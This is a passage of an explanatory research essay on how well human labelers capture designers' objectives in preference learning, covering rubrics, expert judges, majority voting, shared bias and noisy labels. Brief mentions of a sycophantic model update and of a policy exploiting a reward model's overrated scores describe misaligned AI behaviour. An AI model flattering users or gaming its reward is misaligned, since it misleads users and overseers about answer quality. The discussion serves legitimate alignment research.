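Designers can avoid fixing a formula in advance by having labelers judge each quality separately. For a simulated walker, Yuan and colleagues had people compare clips on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. The designers then chose how much of each quality they wanted, and could change their minds without collecting new labels. Five evaluators later watched three clips of an agent trained this way, each meant to look human to a different degree. All five correctly picked the most human clip, and four correctly picked the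 least human. The labelers had been told only that this quality meant similarity to human movement and that falling, shaking or unsteady robots should rank lower. So labelers can sometimes convey a quality that designers have described loosely, though three clips are a very small test.

Even when labelers rate each quality separately, one rating can reflect more than one quality. The instructions defined stride as the greatest distance between the feet, but also told labelers to mark down a robot that was falling or unsteady. A robot that falls with its legs wide apart therefore gets a low rating for stride. This rule prevents designers from accidentally rewarding falls, but it also means the labels don't measure stride alone.

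### Telling people that they are training an AI

Labelers may also answer differently depending on what they think their answers will be used for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing, so someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

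The team ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants who played for between $1 and $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants who learned that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after hearing that their decisions no longer trained the AI.

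The changed answers are a distortion if designers want an AI that predicts how people ordinarily behave, but they may be the better data if designers want one that behaves as people think it should. A labeler comparing two replies faces a similar choice. As a customer, they might like a reply that promises a refund against company policy, but think an AI shouldn't make such promises. The instruction to pick the better reply doesn't specify which judgment to give.

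Participants in the game made their own decisions and had no designer's objective to reproduce, so the experiments don't show how much this affects paid labelers. Paid labelers usually know they are training an AI, and telling them to ignore that may not be enough, since the effect lasted after the training had supposedly ended. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) examine whether people change their behavior intuitively, out of social norms, or deliberately, for their own gain. The answer matters to designers because instructions can change a deliberate strategy more easily than a habit.

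### Following a mistaken rubric

A rubric is a detailed list of what to reward and what to penalize. It can make labelers agree with one another without bringing them closer to the objective. Suppose that designers want cars that feel safe to passengers. Labelers who get only a short description choose the safer-feeling car 70 percent of the time, and their slips are independent. Two of them then agree on 58 percent of pairs:

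$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

The designers now add a rubric under which the faster car wins if neither crashes. If all labelers follow it perfectly, they agree on every pair. But if the faster car feels safer in only 60 percent of pairs, label match falls from 70 to 60 percent. The errors are also harder to notice because the labelers all agree.

Instructions pass on designers' mistakes as well as their knowledge. The rule about staying upright, for example, drew on the designers' knowledge and probably helped the Ant robot. What the instructions leave out can matter too, as with the simulated walker that learned to run because its instructions didn't mention feet.

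Some instructions also include goals that labelers can't judge. Yuan and colleagues told labelers that walking and hopping robots should minimize energy use, which is largely invisible in a video. None of the rules that followed mentioned it. Labelers who followed those rules could agree almost perfectly with the researchers while ignoring part of the stated goal.

Labelers' agreement with the people who wrote the rubric can't reveal what the rubric omits, because both groups are applying the same list. The 98 percent in the driving task measures this kind of agreement. The match rates of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise measure how well people followed a rule, and the poor rewards learned from partial return show why following a rule well isn't enough.

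Researchers could test whether a rubric improves accuracy by giving one group the rubric and another a one-sentence description, then having both label items with verified answers. No experiment in this section does this. The closest evidence is the small 2026 test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a list of requirements linked to evidence didn't help people catch more of a web-browsing agent's errors. But each list applied to only one answer, so a good general rubric could still help more.

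When no verified answers exist, designers can still look for where a rubric departs from people's judgment. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend testing models on direct verdicts from the setting where the models will be used, even if the training labels describe only features. Designers could check a rubric for labelers the same way, by collecting some overall verdicts from people who haven't seen the scoring formula and rereading the cases where those verdicts conflict with the formula's scores. Some conflicts will come from careless labelers, but others will come from something the designers left out of the rubric.

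## Do expert labelers recover the objective better?

Designers can also try to get better labels by hiring people who know more, but knowing more about the subject is different from knowing more about the objective. Suppose a pregnant woman searches for "mercury levels" because she wants to know how much tuna she can safely eat. A chemist can tell which pages about mercury are accurate, but may not guess that the search is about fish. The woman knows what she wants to find out, but can't tell whether a page's figures are right.

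Let the ground truth be the page that really answers her question better. Suppose a labeler understands the search with probability $m$ and then picks the better of two pages with probability $k$, while a labeler who misunderstands it does no better than a coin flip. Then

$$\text{label match} = mk + \frac{1-m}{2}$$

Some made-up numbers show how the two kinds of knowledge combine.

| Labeler | Understands the search | Then picks the better page | Label match |
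|---|---|---|---|
| The searcher | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Generalist | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Generalist who has read an explanation of the search | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Chemist | 60% | 95% | 77% |
| Chemist who has read the explanation | 100% | 95% | 95% |

With these numbers, explaining the search to a generalist helps almost as much as hiring a chemist and explaining nothing. Hiring the chemist without explaining the search gives only about half the benefit of doing both.

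### People who wrote the search and people who didn't

Web search is a good test of this because companies have long hired people to judge whether a page is useful for somebody else's search. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges. The first had written the search requests and knew the subject, the second knew the subject but hadn't written the requests, and the third hadn't written the requests and didn't know the subject.

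*Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) reports that the people who wrote the requests agreed more with other experts than with non-experts, though agreement between the groups was low. Subject knowledge therefore brought labelers closer to what the requester wanted, but left a large gap.

The choice of judges had small but consistent effects on search systems' scores and rankings. Ellen Voorhees had earlier found that changing the judges made little difference to rankings. Two versions of the 2008 abstract draw different conclusions from these effects. The one on Microsoft's site warns that outsiders may not be able to replace experts. The one on the site of NIST, the US standards agency, concludes that outsiders may be able to replace them, with some caution. NIST lists the paper under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues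 (2008). In both versions, the preferred judges are the people who wrote the requests.

Subject experts may do better partly because they are better at guessing the objective. A programmer, for example, knows what someone who searches for an error message probably needs. *How evaluator domain expertise affects search result relevance judgments* (Kinney, Huffman and Zhai, 2008) compared experts with generalists on searches about programming and biomedicine. The generalists gave shallow and inaccurate ratings, and they disagreed about what the searches meant significantly more often than experts did. They also often seemed to give up and match keywords.

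Bailey's comparison had no group that knew what it wanted but didn't know the subject, although many search engine users are in this position. Chouldechova and Mease came closer to testing such a group. Paid assessors contributed 23,530 searches from their own histories. The researchers then showed two sets of ten results to the person who had made the search and to other assessors, without telling anyone whose search it was. They had made one set by degrading Google's ranking, so the other was better on average. The table shows how many assessors they would have needed to establish which set was better.

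| How the worse results differed | Original searchers needed | Other people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Results 42–50 in place of 12–20 | 19 | 24 |
| Two high results swapped with two lower ones | 191 | 322 |
| Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 |
| Result 21 inserted among results 12–19 | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| Results for the search with its third word missing | 24 | 43 |

The original searchers had a small advantage on a single judgment. Their margin, the share who picked the better set minus the share who picked the worse one, was 0.3 to 4.9 percentage points higher. This can still save many labels, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. For example, if the margin rises from 12 to 16 points, designers need 44 percent fewer labels.

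Memory may explain some of the advantage. The two largest savings come from experiments in which the better set was Google's actual top ten, which the searchers may have recognized. In the two experiments that ruled this out, the savings were 21 and 11 percent, and only the 21 percent saving reflects a statistically significant difference between the groups.

### Checking hired labelers against searchers at Bing

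*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger ground truth. Microsoft's Bing had collected ratings from people who judged results for their own searches, at or near the time they searched. These ratings gave about 2.5 million pairs of a preferred and a less preferred result, in about ten languages. The team then measured how well other labelers predicted those preferences.

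| Labelers | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

The team doesn't give the typical workers' accuracy. If it was 60 percent, the employees' accuracy was about 74 percent and GPT-4's was about 77. The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who work on measuring search quality. They weren't experts on the search topics, so their advantage probably came from knowing what searchers want. Some of the ground truth came from employees' own searches, which may also have made it easier for their colleagues to predict.

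The best crowd workers, whom Microsoft had recruited and trained for this work and supervised closely, had about four fifths of the employees' advantage. Knowledge of the objective can therefore be at least partly taught, although selection may explain some of the gain. In a typical misunderstanding, a labeler doesn't realize that someone typed the name of a site in order to go there, and so doesn't reward the search engine for putting that site first.

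GPT-4 had an advantage because Thomas and colleagues tried different prompts and chose one that matched searchers' preferences well, which in effect fitted the model to the objective. In a separate test on a public collection, GPT-4's kappa with the people who had written the search requests ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 paraphrases of the same instructions. Stating which documents counted as relevant raised kappa by 0.06 on average, and asking for separate ratings of topic and trustworthiness raised it by 0.21. Telling the model that it was a "search quality rater" lowered it by 0.04.

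When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's more accurate labels and changed nothing else, relevance improved by as much as it normally does in about six months.

All these figures use the searcher's judgment as the correct answer. The team acknowledges that distracting captions or unreliable pages can mislead searchers too. In the mercury example, a chemist who corrected the woman's mistakes would score as less accurate.

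### Careful outsiders and careless insiders

In *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2023) examined such mistakes directly, because the researchers were also the searchers. Seven of them wrote 50 search requests based on their own interests and judged about 200 pages for each. One request was for details of Google's firing of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Five computer science students and five professional labelers then judged the same pages, working from a short description of each request.

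| | Researchers who wrote the requests | Students | Professional labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per page | 26 seconds | 21 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Pages judged relevant | 31% | 46% | 36% |
| Agreement with the researchers (kappa) | – | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Match with the researchers' ranking of 18 search systems (Kendall's tau) | – | 0.49 | 0.74 |

(Agreement and ranking cover the half of the requests for which everybody saw the pages in the same order. This kappa counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one.)

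The rankings based on the professionals' labels ordered about 87 percent of pairs of systems the same way as the researchers' labels did, compared with about 75 percent for the students. Neither group had written the requests, and the researchers hadn't chosen either group for its knowledge of the topics. Sakai and colleagues suspect that the professionals were more motivated and experienced, since their reputation with their employer depended on their work, while the students were only paid by the hour. The ranking figures are imprecise because there were so few systems, and the difference in kappa isn't statistically significant. But the comparison suggests that in studies of expertise, a gap between experts and laypeople may come from how carefully each group worked.

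The researchers then reread pages that they had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, and changed their minds about almost half. These were the pages they were most likely to have misjudged, and knowing that two other people disagreed may have swayed them. Still, people's first judgments are evidently an imperfect record of what they themselves want.

Outsiders can do well if they get a full explanation. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) recruited 20 volunteers at the University of Sheffield. Each explained what they were looking for, why they wanted it, and what would make a page relevant or irrelevant. Other participants, who generally knew and cared less about the topic, took longer to judge the pages but agreed closely with the person who had made the search. Sakai and colleagues report that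 Kinney and colleagues found generalists' labels improved when experts wrote a statement of what the search was for. These results match the mercury example, where the explanation brings the generalist up to the searcher's level.

That works when an ordinary reader can apply the explanation. Someone who speaks no German still couldn't tell whether a German translation is accurate.

### Translators and crowd workers

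In translation, the objective is comparatively easy to explain. A good translation has the same meaning as the original and reads naturally. Noticing where a translation fails is harder, so knowledge of the subject should matter more.

For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) hired professional translators to judge the best systems from a 2020 translation competition in two language pairs. The translators could read the whole document and recorded the specific errors they found, using the standard Multidimensional Quality Metrics classification. They clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, and their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one crowd workers had produced for the competition. Some automatic metrics did better than the crowd workers.

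Designers who relied on the crowd could therefore have chosen a different system. But the comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because the professionals also used a more demanding method. Laypeople who had to mark every error might do better than laypeople who gave an overall impression. There was also no verified answer, so when professionals prefer human translations, they may be noticing errors that others miss or favoring choices they would have made themselves. The automatic metrics did "better" only in that they came closer to the professionals' scores.

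*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives a reason to expect expertise to matter more as systems improve. In 2018, researchers reported that bilingual crowd workers saw no significant difference between a machine's translations and a professional's. But the studies that had justified using crowd workers dated from when machine translation was much worse. Almost any bilingual reader can spot a garbled sentence, but noticing a slightly wrong legal term takes more skill, and some errors show up only when one reads the surrounding sentences.

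Research on search provides some support for this idea. According to Wakeling and colleagues, an earlier study found that crowd workers and experts ranked search results similarly overall, but experts were better at distinguishing between very good results. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) had new labelers relabel a standard search test from 2019. The new labelers often disagreed with the original labels, but the ranking of search systems stayed roughly the same. The best systems now score about as well on this test as the human judges, so it can no longer meaningfully separate those systems from people. Current language models are in a similar position on many tasks, which makes older evidence that crowd workers are good enough less reassuring.

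### Physicians who disagree

Physicians can be far from agreeing with one another, which suggests that expertise doesn't settle which answer is better. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health, shows this disagreement. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion describes something that an answer should or shouldn't contain.

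To check its automated grader, OpenAI also had physicians decide whether each of 29,511 answers met a particular criterion, drawn from 34 that apply to many conversations. The physicians made 60,896 judgments, about two per answer. Agreement is measured with balanced F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally even if one is much rarer. A perfect match scores 1.

| Grader | Agreement with physicians (balanced F1) |
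|---|---|
| Average physician | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 |

These figures come from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which tested the DeepSeek model and took the other two scores from the original HealthBench paper. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, reran GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 answers and also got 0.71.

If "met" and "not met" were equally common and physicians erred equally in both directions, a score of 0.65 would mean two physicians agreed on 65 percent of answers, a kappa of only 0.30. If one verdict is much more common, raw agreement could be considerably higher. Even so, these physicians were checking whether an answer met one specific criterion, which should be easier to agree on than a free choice between two answers.

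A grader can match physicians better than they match one another by making fewer careless mistakes, or by sticking to the most common view when opinions differ. GPT-4.1's higher score therefore doesn't show that it knows more medicine. The figures also don't include laypeople, so they don't measure how much medical training helps.

Automated graders that imitate experts are spreading because professional judgment is expensive. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares models' work with that of industry professionals on economically valuable tasks, includes such a grader so that more people can use the test. These graders can reproduce what experts have in common, including standards the designers never asked for.

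### Standards that experts bring with them

Physicians may disagree because they want different things from an answer. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking some elements above others. Different answers may therefore be held to different, subjective standards, and it is unclear whether a high-scoring answer follows authoritative guidelines. The GAPS team has an interest in making this criticism, since its own test derives criteria from guidelines automatically. But the problem is real if designers want guideline-based medicine and instead get the habits of whichever physician wrote the criteria.

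A physician, for example, may mark down any answer that doesn't advise seeing a doctor, while a designer may want a search summary that only answers the question. *Does the Citation Matter?* therefore includes an analysis without the criteria about seeking or referring to care. Designers can use the same method to find out how much a score depends on one professional norm. If removing the norm changes which model scores highest, they have to decide whether they want that norm in the score.

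Experts can even do worse than laypeople in their own field. Wakeling and colleagues cite a study by Efthimiadis and Hotchkiss of searches for legal documents, in which people without legal training gave better judgments than people with it. Perhaps the lawyers relied on their own sense of what matters in a case, while the others kept to the written request.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure that addresses this risk. Senior experts first write down the standards. Other experts, such as tenured scholars or journalists who have covered a subject for decades, must then apply those standards consistently to models' answers, without redefining them. A senior expert settles each disagreement, and if the same disagreement keeps coming up, the team assumes the standard is ambiguous and revises it. The procedure thus explains the objective even to people with decades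 of experience. It brings labels closer to what the senior experts want, which helps designers only if they want the same thing.

For some objectives, laypeople are the right judges. If designers want a health answer that patients can follow, a physician who already understands the terms is poorly placed to judge whether they can. Similarly, the person who wrote a question is well placed to judge whether a reply answered what they meant, as Anthropic's workers could because they wrote their own questions. But users' approval isn't always the objective, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed.

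The experts who labeled the *Preference Transformer* clips had both kinds of knowledge, so their success is little evidence of how well hired outside experts would do. When nobody has both kinds, designers can divide the labeling among people who each have one. For an answer about medication, physicians can judge whether the dose is safe, and patients can judge whether they would know what to do after reading it.

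## Can many labelers correct one another's errors?

Designers who can't find better labelers can ask several ordinary ones to judge each pair and go with the majority. Suppose five labelers are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently. The probability that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

If each labeler is right only 40 percent of the time on some misleading kind of pair, the same calculation gives 32 percent, and adding more labelers lowers that figure further. The last column of the table assumes 80 percent ordinary pairs and 20 percent misleading ones.

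| Labelers per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | On misleading pairs | On the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |

A designer who tracked only the overall figure would see the crowd improving while it got the misleading pairs wrong more and more often.

### Errors that labelers share

These figures assume that labelers err independently, which is often false. The earlier labeler who goes by supporting quotations is right 75 percent of the time, and a majority of five independent labelers that accurate would be right 90 percent of the time. But if all five use the quotation rule, they make the same choice whenever only one answer has a quotation, and each flips a coin on the other pairs. The majority is then right 75 percent of the time, however many people vote.

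The experiment by Metcalf and colleagues suggests that real labelers' errors overlap too. If each of the fifty people who judged a pair had independently been right 60 percent of the time, the majority would have been right on more than 90 percent of pairs. In the first round, the majority matched the scripted labeler on only 58 to 75 percent. Declared ties and a shared tendency to judge by regret may explain some of the shortfall. High agreement wasn't a sign of good labels either, since training only on the pairs with the most agreement didn't help.

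### Random flips and shared bias

Random errors are much less harmful. Suppose that a labeler prefers A to B with probability $P$, and that a slip reverses the answer with probability $e$, whatever the pair. The labeler chooses A either by preferring it and not slipping, or by preferring B and slipping:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

As long as the flip rate $e$ is below one half, $1-2e$ is positive, so a stronger preference still gives a higher observed value. With a flip rate of 20 percent, a 90 percent preference shows up as 74 percent and a 60 percent preference as 56 percent. At a flip rate of one half, every pair shows up as 50 percent, so the preferences can't be recovered from the labels.

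Flips make each label less informative, so designers need more labels. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies the margin over 50 percent by $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of that margin. Compared with no flips, a flip rate of 20 percent requires about 2.8 times as many labels, and a rate of 40 percent about 25 times as many.

Extra labels can correct random errors even when they are on different pairs. A reward model combines what it learns from similar pairs, so judging 500 pairs once may correct random errors about as well as judging 100 pairs five times, and it covers more kinds of behavior. Having several labelers judge some of the same pairs is still useful for measuring how much they disagree.

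A shared bias doesn't shrink with more labels of either kind. Suppose that every labeler gives a bonus of $b$ to longer or more confident answers, and that B is such an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P_{\text{observed}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(R_A - R_B - b))}$$

If A is really better by 1 but the labelers' bias gives B a bonus of 1.5, they choose A only 38 percent of the time. An unbiased labeler would choose it 73 percent of the time. Collecting a thousand labels instead of ten gives a more precise estimate of the 38 percent but doesn't move it toward 73.

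### Why search rankings survive disagreement

Research on search engines offers the best evidence that unreliable judgments can add up to a reliable result. Judges disagreed widely even in the first recorded test, from the 1950s, which Saracevic (2008) recounts in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*. Two competing groups searched the same 15,000 documents for answers to 98 requests. They agreed on only 30.9 percent of the relevant documents, even after considering each other's choices, and the test ended at that point.

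Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, examined whether disagreement about which documents are relevant changes which search system looks best. The data came from TREC, a series of search competitions run by NIST. For each of 48 requests, the person who wrote the request judged the documents, and two other people then judged a sample of them. The writer and a second judge agreed on only 42 to 49 percent of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis, puts the figure for all the documents at only 30 to 35 percent, because the sample overrepresented relevant documents.

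Yet the rankings of the systems hardly changed. NIST gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings based on different sets of judgments, which means that about 97 percent of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, reports similar results with other requests, measures and groups of judges.

The flip formula explains much of this. Suppose 50 percent of one system's results are relevant and 40 percent of another's are. A judge who reverses 20 percent of labels at random will find 50 and 44 percent relevant. A strict judge who rejects four in ten relevant pages, and makes no other mistakes, will find 30 and 24 percent. The two judges give different scores, but both rank the better system first. Averaging over 48 requests also reduces the effect of a judge's unusual reading of any one request. Saracevic notes that a 1992 study did find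 many noticeable differences on single requests.

The ranking of systems stays stable only if judges' errors have little to do with which system found the page. If judges overrate long pages and one system returns longer pages, that system gains on every request. Carterette and Soboroff found in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* that systematic errors by some judges can greatly affect rankings.

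Their simulations also showed that lenient judges disrupt rankings while strict ones don't, according to the 2012 reanalysis. This is probably because relevant documents are rare, making up about 8 in every 100 in Voorhees's data. Out of every 100 documents, a judge who wrongly accepts a tenth of the irrelevant ones adds about 9 false ones, more than all the relevant documents together, while a judge who wrongly rejects a tenth of the relevant ones loses less than one.

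The 2019 search test from the previous section did not explain what searchers wanted. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers relabel it, and the new labels' kappa with the original ones was only 0.11 to 0.19 on a four-grade scale. For a search about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one judge imagined a worried sibling and another imagined someone with medical knowledge. The old and new labels still ranked systems similarly (Kendall's tau was about 0.9), but systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank the most. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of improving systems on the same test have fitted some of them to the original judges' opinions.

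Reward learning is closer to that last case. Nobody had trained the systems in Voorhees's study on the judges' mistakes. Training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, so an error that affects few ordinary answers can affect most of the policy's answers. Labels may therefore be accurate enough to rank finished models but not to train one.

### Choices that people don't recognize

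Pooling also requires each label to record something the labeler thinks. Psychologists have found that when an experimenter secretly swaps the photograph a person picked for the one they rejected, most people don't notice, and many explain why they "chose" the rejected one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this effect, called choice blindness, in RLHF labeling.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some choices, the researchers showed them one answer on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, the researchers showed the answer the participant had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. One participant had picked an answer about how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The answer shown instead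 called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

In 21 percent of the swaps, people gave reasons that fit the swapped answer. In another 34.5 percent, their reasons fit the answer they had originally picked, so they apparently had a basis for that choice even though they didn't object to the swap. Most of the remaining reasons were vague. The page never showed the two answers side by side, which made the swap harder to spot. In ordinary labeling nobody swaps the answers, so the dataset records the original choice. The experiment therefore suggests that a labeler's later explanation is a poor check on a label, but it doesn't show that the label was arbitrary.

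Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1 percent of pairs, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences. Pooling labels could still help. Two labelers would also agree on 56 percent of pairs if each matched a shared ordering two thirds of the time and they made errors independently, and a majority vote of five such labelers would be right 79 percent of the time. If labelers share no ordering, however, the majority vote only shows which answer is more popular.

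### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also trained reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's comparisons after reversing a random share of the labels. On new pairs, Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the preferred answer on average. A small model's margin halved when 16.3 percent of labels were wrong, and a larger model's halved at 32.6 percent. Accuracy changed little, with the small model's falling by 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points when 10, 20 and 30 percent of labels were reversed.

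The flip formula predicts this pattern. With 16 percent of labels reversed, a 90 percent preference appears in the labels as 77 percent. Under Bradley-Terry, that cuts the reward difference nearly in half, from 2.2 to 1.2, but the better answer still scores higher.

The loss can still affect what a system produces. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scored the picks with a model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less this selection improved the answers. With half of the labels reversed, it didn't improve them at all, but the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers increased. Designers who watched only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the answers were improving.

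Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest margins, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because people are least sure about close pairs, but an unsure labeler still gets about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed all of them, as a strong shared bias would.

### Do labels record preferences at all?

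Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't reflect a stable preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The team looked for signs of this in two datasets, PRISM, where people score AI answers from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is on the same scale.

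One person in PRISM scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 29 percent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30.

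The team then classified 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They concluded that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. The cases were selected for inconsistency, so these numbers don't show how common such labels are. The conversation before the prompt may also have differed between occasions, which can change how good an answer is.

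Inconsistency would be especially harmful if it pushed labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of labelers gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. But the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come partly from the scale. A person who scores every dangerous prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent people also removes lenient ones. PluriHarms leaves open whether removing inconsistent labelers would improve a reward model.

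The best reply to their argument is that statistical models can treat unstable answers as noise. If a third of labels are coin flips, the effect is the same as reversing a sixth of all labels, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that repeated labels can measure. Comparisons may also be steadier than scores, because a person whose idea of "50" drifts from day to day can still consistently prefer one answer to another.

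They respond that different kinds of instability need different remedies. Designers can discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but they need to improve the question if its wording influenced the answer. When labels are pooled, random answers cancel out, but a wording effect may push all the labelers the same way.

Designers can look for both by giving a labeler the same pair twice, with the order or the wording changed. This check won't catch a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the designers meant informative, because that labeler is consistently applying a different objective.

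### Giving reliable labelers more weight

A majority vote counts a careless labeler as much as a careful one. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, instead weight each vote by the labeler's estimated reliability, without using any known answers. They rely on the fact that accurate labelers agree with one another more often. If two labelers are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ and err independently, then

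$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Suppose that one careful labeler is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 60 percent of the time. The careful labeler agrees with each of the others on 58 percent of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52 percent. These three rates are enough to work out all three accuracies. A majority vote would be right 79 percent of the time, but a weighted vote would follow the careful labeler and be right 90 percent of the time.

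For larger crowds, the method estimates the weights from the whole table of how labelers' answers vary together. With each answer $f_i$ recorded as +1 for A or −1 for B, the pooled label is

$$\text{label} = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i f_i\Big)$$

where the weight $w_i$ is roughly proportional to $2p_i - 1$.

The researchers tested weighting on crowds of 7, 11 and 15 simulated labelers, with error rates mostly between 15 and 40 percent. It beat the majority vote in about 90 percent of crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points, and helped most when labelers differed widely in skill. In one crowd where it reduced errors by about 4 points, the resulting agents also earned more reward on all three robot tasks. The method needs every labeler to judge every pair, which is expensive.

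The weights can also reveal a minority with a different objective. In one test, 11 simulated labelers wanted a hopping robot to move forward fast and 4 wanted it to jump high, and the weights separated the two groups. After more training, the robot did both, so the groups no longer disagreed and the weights no longer separated them.

The method cannot detect an error that most labelers share. If the three labelers were instead right 10, 40 and 40 percent of the time, they would still agree with one another on 58, 58 and 52 percent of pairs, so agreement alone can't distinguish the two cases. Chhan and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most of the crowd shares the true objective. If 11 of 15 labelers go by supporting quotations and 4 check the facts, the method will treat the fact-checkers as the minority who depart from the true objective.

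To find out which group is right, designers need outside information, such as a set of pairs with verified answers. Even a small set is usually enough, since out of 50 pairs, labelers who are right 70 percent of the time would get about 35 right, and those who are right 40 percent of the time would get about 20. But the set has to consist of the kind of pair that labelers get wrong. A random sample may contain only a few of these, so designers have to suspect a particular weakness before they can test for it.
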